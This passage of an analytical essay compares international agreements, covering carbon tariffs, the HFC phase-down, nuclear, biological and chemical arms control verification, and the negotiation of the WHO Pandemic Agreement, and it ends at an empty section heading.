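The ozone treaty's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, and dropped the idea as impractical. A customs officer can check what is in a refrigerator, but not which solvent somebody used to clean a circuit board. Almost all the carbon in trade raises the same difficulty as the solvent. A steel beam, for example, contains none of the carbon dioxide from the furnace. Nearly everything a country exports also takes some fossil fuel to make, so a ban on all such goods would stop most trade. It would cost the members about as much as it cost outsiders, who would therefore have little reason to believe the members would impose it.

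Nordhaus proposed a way round this in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge one low tariff on all imports from outsiders, so nobody would have to measure the carbon in a product. A small tariff can even benefit a large importing group, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the market, so the threat to impose it is believable. In his model of fifteen regions, no coalition lasted without penalties. A tariff of a few percent brought most regions into a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton participation stayed low even with a tariff of 10 percent.

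In the model, outsiders do not retaliate, but China or the United States probably would, and a general tariff on non-members would be hard to defend under world trade rules. A club must also start with enough large economies for the tariff to hurt. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating among only the twenty or so largest emitters, and argues that emissions would still fall if those countries split into two or three rival treaties. Such talks would cover most emissions, since the G20 countries produce about three quarters of them.

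The European Union has tried something narrower, a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have owed the charge since January 2026 and start paying it in 2027. The EU will phase it in over several years and subtract any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and Europe's carbon price is €75 a tonne. Once fully phased in, the charge is €150. If the exporting country has its own carbon price of €50 a tonne, the importer owes Europe only €50, and the other €100 goes to the exporting country's treasury.

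This gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, and Turkey, which sells a great deal to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market. But the levy depends on the carbon in a shipment, not on whether the exporting country has joined an agreement. An exporter can send Europe the steel from its cleanest mill and sell the rest elsewhere without changing how it makes any of it. India and China call the levy protectionist. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, it protects producers from being undercut, in this case European ones, but it puts much less pressure on governments than the ban did.

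### What the problem supplied and what the negotiators added

HFCs help a little further in separating the effects of the treaty's design from those of the problem it addressed, because they warm the climate as carbon dioxide does but come from the same industry as CFCs.

| | CFCs | HFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplied by the problem** | | | |
| Main harm | Loss of ozone | Warming | Warming |
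| Sources | A few dozen producers | Few producers | Nearly every business and household |
| Substitutes when talks began | In prospect | Available for many uses | Costly for most uses |
| Present in the traded goods | Often | Often | Hardly ever |
| **Added by design** | | | |
| Trade ban on outsiders | From 1990 | From 2033 | None |
| Fund for the extra cost of cuts | Yes | Yes | Climate aid, not tied to agreed cuts |
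| Limits that members can tighten by vote | Yes | Yes | None |

When a country gives up HFCs, the benefit is spread across the world, just as it is when a country burns less coal. Yet world production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat, while emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025. An effective treaty is therefore possible even when the harm is worldwide. The Secretariat says limits on production suited HFCs better than the climate regime's limits on emissions because substitutes existed for many uses. American chemical companies made some of those substitutes and lobbied the Senate to ratify the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs. DuPont's commercial interests had earlier helped bring about the ban on CFCs.

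The HFC agreement also started with a working fund, expert panels and nearly three decades of established practice, so its success cannot show whether the industry or the institutions mattered more. The ban on trade with non-members is still years away, which suggests that 175 states joined for other reasons, though some may have joined in anticipation of it. Negotiators could copy the panels, the voting rule, the entry threshold and the fund for almost any technology, as long as someone wants the result and can pay for it. But a trade ban works only if non-members want something the members control, and the members can withhold it without seriously harming themselves.

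## How states check on each other: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

An inspector looking for hidden weapons may learn a great deal about a country's defences, because states keep weapons in the places they most want to protect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Customs checks for CFCs in refrigerators avoid this problem because they reveal nothing about the exporting country's defences.

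### What else an inspector sees

Arms races pose the same puzzle as war does in Fearon's account. Two rivals that both build up their forces may end up no safer and much poorer, so both would gain from an agreement to build less, yet they seldom reach one. Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete to explain this, as is usual, by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, since a state can remove the suspicion by letting its rival inspect its forces. States often refuse because the inspectors would also learn where to attack.

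Suppose a state that breaks an arms agreement gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 30 if its rival finds out. It will keep the agreement if the chance of detection is at least 25 percent. Each site it opens to inspectors adds 5 points to that chance, so it has to open at least five. But each open site also gives the rival military knowledge worth 2, and the agreement is worth 13 to the rival. With seven sites open, the knowledge is worth 14, so the rival does better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. The agreement therefore holds only if five or six sites are open.

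| Situation | Open sites needed to deter cheating | Most sites it is safe to open | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected cheating gains 10 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Undetected cheating gains 20 | 8 | 6 | No |
| The same, but satellites already give a 20 percent chance of detection | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Cheating gains 20, but each visit reveals half as much | 8 | 12 | Yes |

If visits revealed only cheating, the state could open all its sites, and an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this result. Their model leaves out domestic politics, though, and assumes each side knows how much the other stands to gain.

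The great powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit battleships. They needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard where any spy could see it. They never agreed to limit aircraft between the world wars, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspectors to check on Germany. Britain refused to admit any, partly because its own stocks of war material were so low. If France had learned of what a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

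Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's examples. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The office that hid these programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he slept in the palaces large enough to hide a laboratory. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA placed agents in the inspection teams. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to the palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

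Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam would have let the inspectors in if doing so had not endangered his own security, and that there would then have been no war. It is plausible that he would have let them in, but less certain that this would have prevented the war, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and some officials wanted it for other reasons.

### The Baruch Plan

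In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, advised that inspection alone could not stop other countries from building them. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. The committee proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, so that any such plant in national hands would itself be a violation.

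The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June, adding that violators would face certain punishment and that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to start with a ban, destroy all bombs within three months, and set up controls afterward. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

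Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and industry while the United States still had the only bombs, and the survey would also have served as a list of targets. Losing the veto would have made matters worse, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the Security Council. But a plan without Baruch's additions would probably have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

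The CIA described the dilemma in a 1951 report cited by Coe and Vaynman. More thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things, but would also reveal more American secrets.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave up the idea of treating all states alike. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA check. In return they got access to civil nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were making the same promise.

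This bargain eases the trade-off between transparency and security because the inspectors visit mostly civil plants, which hold few military secrets, and work for an international agency that is supposed to report only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that such an agency helps only if both sides trust it, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows how an agency can lose that trust.

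The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, begin when a government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it.

The agency then keeps accounts for each plant. It takes the opening stock, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with what is there. If a plant began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 40 and shipped 35, it should hold 105. If it holds 103, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.

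Inspectors visit to check these books. They count containers, weigh some, take samples from others, and put seals and cameras on material that nobody is supposed to move. They can rely heavily on sampling. If a plant has emptied 5 of its 100 containers, inspectors who open 10 at random have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one empty one, and those who open 45 have a 95 percent chance.

Accounting works less well at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its figures could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency depends much more on cameras, seals and inspectors who are always on site at these plants.

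Until the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what governments had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, and found the declared fuel in order. After the 1991 war they learned that Iraqi scientists had been working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the agency's members approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state also reports its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its production of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places with a day's notice, or two hours' notice if the place is on a site they are already visiting. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped. The protocol binds only states that accept it, and more than 140 have.

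Inspectors using the new methods caught North Korea lying about its plutonium more than a decade before it tested a bomb, but the treaty's other members never found a penalty severe enough to deter it. North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. It refused to let them see two waste sites, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

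### From satellites to factory gates

The superpowers began with limits they could check from space. Coe and Vaynman compare a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which led to limits on missile launchers in 1972. By then both sides had good spy satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

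Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see how many warheads each missile carries. SALT I therefore limited launchers, which both sides could verify, but not the number of warheads per missile. Both sides then continued the arms race by fitting more warheads to each missile.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that were hard to track by satellite because they were small and carried on trucks. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American weapons factories.

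In the second round, the two sides settled for each watching the gate of one of the other's missile factories, using a sensor that would reveal a banned missile without showing how the permitted ones worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons from the warheads of two Soviet missiles to tell them apart, since they looked the same from outside. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

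Coe and Vaynman credit better-designed inspections and a Soviet reassessment of the risk. The Politburo had concluded that the army was hiding its own incompetence more than any real secrets. This reassessment came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, so the change of leader may have mattered as much as the sensors. Vaynman develops that idea in a 2026 book, arguing that domestic upheaval can lead rivals that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an arms control agreement with intensive verification.

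Later treaties went further. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) summarises the last of them, New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts draped covers over its warheads and then opened its nose. The inspectors could count the warheads by the bumps under the covers without learning anything about their design.

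### Fewer warheads and fewer nuclear states

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia held about 90 percent of these warheads.

Inspection explains only part of this fall of more than 80 percent. None of the treaties between Washington and Moscow let inspectors watch the other side take a warhead apart. The treaties limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and each side decided how many old warheads to scrap. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The end of the Cold War had left both countries with far more weapons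 than they wanted.

The number of nuclear-armed states has also stayed well below what people once feared. In March 1963, when there were four, President John F. Kennedy said there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By the end of 1975, six states had tested a bomb, and Israel probably had one without having announced a test. Today there are nine nuclear-armed states. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

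Kennedy meant his figures as a warning of what would happen if nobody acted, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome doesn't measure what the NPT achieved. American protection gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to want a bomb, and American threats to withdraw it helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The inspectors made this pressure more effective by showing where to apply it.

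### What still operates in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals. The pandemic had already halted the treaty's inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's exchange of information, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. The right to inspect under that treaty had ended in 2001, and by the American account Russia began testing the missile several years later.

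Moscow offered to keep New START's main limits for a while. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that would include China, and by August Moscow and Washington were not talking. The Russian offer would not have restored inspections. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but as in 1972 they cannot count the warheads inside.

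On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reports. They also agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and promised no cuts, and that China objects to joint limits because its arsenal is much smaller. The declaration alone is a poor guide to what states will do next. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, and the five original nuclear powers used them in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

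The NPT's members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News.

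Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute has blocked each of the last three conferences, and argues that the conferences should stop focusing on such issues. On that view, the failures reflect the consensus rule more than the level of support for the treaty. The NPT still has 191 members, and they made arrangements for the next review cycle, according to *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (Việt Nam News, 2026). IAEA inspectors still work in more than 180 countries.

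The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm to inspection than the lack of a document. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and enrichment plants but much less to military bases. Coe and Vaynman attributed this to the risk that visits to the bases would help someone bomb them. Two nuclear-armed states later bombed plants that were under IAEA safeguards. Even if the attackers used nothing that the inspectors had found, other governments now have a stronger reason to keep their own sites closed.

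### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of all biological weapons. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention now binds 189 states but has no independent inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself.

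The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 because its leaders saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials did not believe this but could not prove otherwise. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

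Visits might have exposed the programme earlier. When British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw huge fermenters and a chamber for testing explosions, and concluded that the Soviets had been making weapons. But they knew where to look because a senior Soviet scientist had defected in 1989.

Biological weapons work is hard to inspect in any country. A vial of bacteria can grow into a military quantity within weeks, staff can sterilise a plant's tanks before inspectors arrive, and the same equipment also makes vaccines. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control suffers when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, because they then have to inspect more closely, and when the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and industry, because inspections then reveal more about the state being inspected.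 Biotechnology has both features. Russian experts who made return visits to American sites in the 1990s, including some that belonged to the drug company Pfizer, claimed to have found a capacity for making weapons there.

The convention's members spent six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. In effect, it claimed that no level of inspection would meet both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

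Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on compliance, verification and other ways to strengthen the convention. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for technical cooperation, but could not reach consensus. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to verify the convention with AI. The working group missed its goal of finishing by the end of that year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says that the convention now faces "a defining test". Its members must hold their next review conference by the end of 2027.

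### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members that had chemical weapons declared them and destroyed them while the inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023, and by then members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. More than half had belonged to Russia.

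OPCW inspectors also visit chemical factories. Companies helped write the rules, which let a plant cover equipment or switch off screens that would reveal trade secrets. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand an inspection of any site on short notice, though no member has ever done so. Only four countries do not belong, and members restrict trade in certain chemicals with them, just as members of the ozone treaty restrict trade with countries outside it.

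The convention's hardest test was Syria, whose forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in the suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after the United States threatened to bomb it and Russia brokered a deal. Yet its forces later used chlorine, and in 2017 they used sarin again. Inspectors had repeatedly said that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later found its air force responsible for several attacks. The penalties were slight. Russia vetoed the renewal of an earlier UN investigation, and the OPCW's members took away Syria's vote in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back to look for any remaining weapons.

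| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force since** | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| **Members** | 191 (Việt Nam News) | 189 (Prior) | 193 |
| **Inspectors** | IAEA | None | OPCW |
| **Weapons destroyed under inspection** | None required | None | 72,304 tonnes |
| **A major violation** | Iraq, before 1991 | Soviet Union, from the 1970s | Syria, after 2013 |
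| **How others found out** | Inspections after a lost war | Defectors, then visits | Victims, samples and inspectors |

### Whether inspection causes restraint

Some strategists think this gives inspectors too much credit. In *House of Cards* (1992), the British-American strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control must fail because states that are likely to fight will not give up the weapons they need. The American think tank NIPP (2026) repeats his argument and adds that the United States tends to stick to agreements long after its opponents have broken them. If the sceptics are right, states give up only weapons that have lost their value to them, and inspectors record disarmament that would have happened anyway.

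Much of the record fits the view that states give up weapons they no longer find useful. The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs after the war in Angola had ended and before any inspector arrived. Most armies had come to see poison gas as a nuisance, since troops with masks can survive it and their stocks were old and leaking. Gas was still useful to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who used it on people without masks, and he kept some of his stock.

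States also sign arms control treaties for reasons other than restraint. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government can sign a treaty to limit its rival's best weapons while still wanting weapons of its own.

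A weapon's value to a state often depends on whether its rival has it too. Argentina and Brazil both ran secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and each worried about the other's. Their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Both had returned to civilian rule by then, which made the decision easier. Still, neither could have been sure of the other without inspections, and in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate only if the other does, both need that assurance to hold back.

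Iraq in the 1990s is harder for the sceptics to explain. Saddam still wanted his weapons and planned to resume work on them once sanctions ended, yet he had suspended it by 1996 under sanctions, air strikes and years of searches. This was a far greater effort than most states would make to restrain a rival. Without inspectors, the states imposing sanctions and carrying out strikes would have known much less about what to target.

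The sceptics have good reason to distrust high rates of compliance. Suppose seven of ten states have no use for a weapon and three intend to build it in secret. If the treaty has no inspections, all ten will sign and 70 percent of members will comply. If it requires inspections, the three will stay out and compliance will rise to 100 percent, although no state has changed its plans. But the seven will still have learned which states refused and that their fellow members are unarmed. If two of the seven would otherwise have armed out of fear of another member, inspections will have prevented two weapons programmes, which the compliance rate does not show.

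## What starts agreements, how long they take and why they last

Inspectors began checking compliance with the ban on chemical weapons in 1997, 82 years after the first large gas attack, near Ypres in Belgium. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents only five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The two cases differ in what prompted governments to negotiate, and even more in what they had to give up.

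### After a fright

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. A long letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October took about twelve hours to arrive in full. The Soviet ambassador later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was having his replies read on Radio Moscow to save time.

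The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It linked teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech. Both sides had suggested better communications at disarmament talks before the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis made the idea urgent. Lyndon Johnson used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain why American aircraft had taken off in the eastern Mediterranean.

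The Soviet government told other countries nothing about Chernobyl for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. That summer, experts took about four weeks to draft a convention that requires a state to report at once any accident that could spread radiation across a border. They started from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before. The agency's members adopted the convention in September, and it took effect a month later.

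Rules on how to run reactors took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it sets general principles instead of detailed technical standards. Members write reports on their plants and question each other about the reports. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed owners to upgrade old plants. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

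Two governments can set up a hotline without giving up any weapons. Each wants its own warnings to get through and wants to receive the other's, and both would soon notice if the line stopped working, so the agreement is close to self-enforcing. A limit on weapons or reactors burdens particular armed forces and companies, which resist it. Negotiators also have to agree on what the limit covers and how to check it, and each side must consider whether the other gains more from it.

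All this takes time, and the pressure a disaster puts on governments fades. If that pressure halves every year, half remains after a one-year negotiation and about 3 percent after a five-year one.

The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere also took years to negotiate, although the superpowers and Britain signed it only nine months after the Cuban crisis. They had started talks in 1958, and they succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which the United States did not want to ban without inspections. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

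States can also ignore a channel as easily as they set it up. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied having had an accident, and no government reported one under the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

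### Experts and paymasters

Some negotiations begin with a scientific warning instead of a disaster. The American political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that such warnings influence governments through "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of what causes a problem, agree on how to test claims about it, and want governments to act. Ministers who face an unfamiliar danger ask these experts for advice. The experts then define the problem, suggest remedies, and sometimes take government posts where they can help carry those remedies out.

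Haas's main case was pollution in the Mediterranean. In the 1970s Israel and its Arab neighbours joined the same plan to clean it up, although some of them had fought a war in 1973. Algeria's government at first suspected that rich countries wanted to hold back its industry, but it came to support the plan after its own marine scientists gained influence. Haas found that governments generally did more where such experts were established in the administration.

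It is hard to tell from the Mediterranean case whether experts changed their governments' minds or governments that already wanted to act hired experts. Climate scientists agree at least as much as the Mediterranean ecologists did, but have achieved much less because cutting carbon emissions costs more. Expert agreement is not strictly necessary either, since states signed the ozone treaty while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Experts probably help most by having a remedy ready and by narrowing the range within which a danger might begin. In the Magdeburg experiments, a narrower range was enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

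Someone also has to bear the early costs. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s became so deep and long because no country would stabilise the world economy. That would have meant buying other countries' goods when nobody else did, continuing to lend abroad, and supplying cash during bank panics. Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could afford it but did not want to.

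The size of that country matters. In the earlier example of the warning system, a state that paid 10 got back only 3. A state with four times as much at stake would get back 12, so it would pay even if no other state did. The United States made this kind of calculation after the Soviet Union broke up, when it paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet nuclear weapons under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

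Kindleberger thought there had to be one stabiliser. Duncan Snidal replied in 1985 that a few states can do the same job together. Suppose two states each have as much at stake as two of the others combined, and a payment of 10 would return 6 to each of them. Neither would pay alone, but both would gain if they paid 5 each. They would have to negotiate that split. A single leader avoids the negotiation, but it can dictate terms and may lose interest.

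### From warning to treaty

The table below shows roughly how long states have taken to agree, in calendar years from an early warning that governments had good reason to take seriously.

| Danger | Early warning | Agreement | In force | Years to agreement | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone loss** | Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | 13 | 15 |
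| **Nuclear weapons** | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 1970 | 23 | 25 |
| **Biological weapons** | Ban on their use in war, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 1975 | 47 | 50 |
| **Chemical weapons** | Gas attack near Ypres, 1915 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 1997 | 78 | 82 |
| **Nuclear accidents** | Fire at Windscale, England, 1957 | Notification convention, 1986 | 1986 | 29 | 29 |
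| **Pandemics** | Review of the 2009 flu pandemic, 2011 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Not yet | 14 | At least 15 |

These intervals depend heavily on when one starts counting. The agreement on nuclear accidents came 29 years after the Windscale fire, which spread radioactive iodine over parts of England, but five months after Chernobyl. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925, ten years after the gas attack at Ypres, although they could still make and store it. The 2011 warning about pandemics came from a committee that reviewed the WHO's response to swine flu and found the world ill-prepared for a severe flu pandemic, but many scientists had said so long before.

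A bigger problem is that the table includes only dangers for which states reached an agreement. It omits the Baruch Plan and the protocol on inspecting biological sites that the United States rejected in 2001. In 1993 the United Nations called for a treaty to end the production of nuclear explosives for weapons, but there is still no such treaty. Talks on a worldwide ban on human cloning ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration.

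Studying only the dangers that led to treaties makes treaties look more likely and quicker to reach than they are. Suppose twelve dangers became known in 1950, and states agreed on treaties for four of them, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, but never for the other eight. The average wait for those four treaties would be 25 years, but only two of the twelve dangers would have had a treaty by then. Nobody has a complete list of the dangers that states might have regulated, so the real proportion is unknown.

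### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. No other peacetime shock since 1945 has affected so many governments at once. If larger shocks produced faster agreements, states should have agreed quickly on how to handle the next pandemic.

The WHO's members agreed fairly quickly on alerts. In June 2024 they amended the health regulations that already obliged them to report outbreaks, adding a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency. The changes took effect in September 2025 for most members, though the United States rejected them.

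The separate treaty has gone more slowly. Members decided in December 2021 to negotiate it and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopted the text on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. But members had postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits derived from them. According to a WHO statement reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until they finish the annex.

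The annex is meant to set up an exchange in which countries where a dangerous virus appears quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and the makers of vaccines, tests and medicines share what they develop. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of their output during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

Poorer countries have reason to want access to vaccines promised in writing before they share virus samples. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might be unable to afford. The WHO's members did not agree on a sharing scheme until 2011, and it covered only pandemic flu. A country that has handed over a virus has nothing left to bargain with. This is another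 commitment problem, which an enforceable contract signed in advance can solve.

In July 2026 the two sides were still divided over such contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Anonymity would make it very hard to hold anyone to a promise, because nobody would know who had used a sequence. The argument for open access is that it lets research start sooner. After Chinese scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus online in January 2020, companies began designing vaccines within days.

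In September, negotiators had also not settled which pathogens the annex would cover or which laboratories and databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a finished text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the chairs spoke of significant progress and that three more rounds will follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 Assembly as the new target.

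Even if members meet the deadline, more than seven years will have passed since the WHO declared the coronavirus an international emergency. Sixty countries must then ratify the Pandemic Agreement. The WHO's tobacco convention needed forty ratifications and took effect 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029.

In 1998, James Fearon offered an explanation for delays like this. The longer states expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. Suppose a disputed clause is worth 2 a year to whichever side wins it, and each side loses 5 if the agreement is delayed by a year. If the agreement will last only two years, winning the clause brings 4, so neither side should hold out. If it will last twenty years, winning brings 40, and a side should hold out for a year if doing so raises its chance of winning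 by more than 12.5 percentage points. This fits Ramakrishnan's report that several delegations told him the stakes were too high to rush.

Fearon's argument also means that whatever makes agreements last can make them slower to reach. A government that wants protection before the next pandemic might therefore do better with a scheme that expires after a few years, though companies would have less reason to adapt to it.

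### Why an institution can outlive its founders

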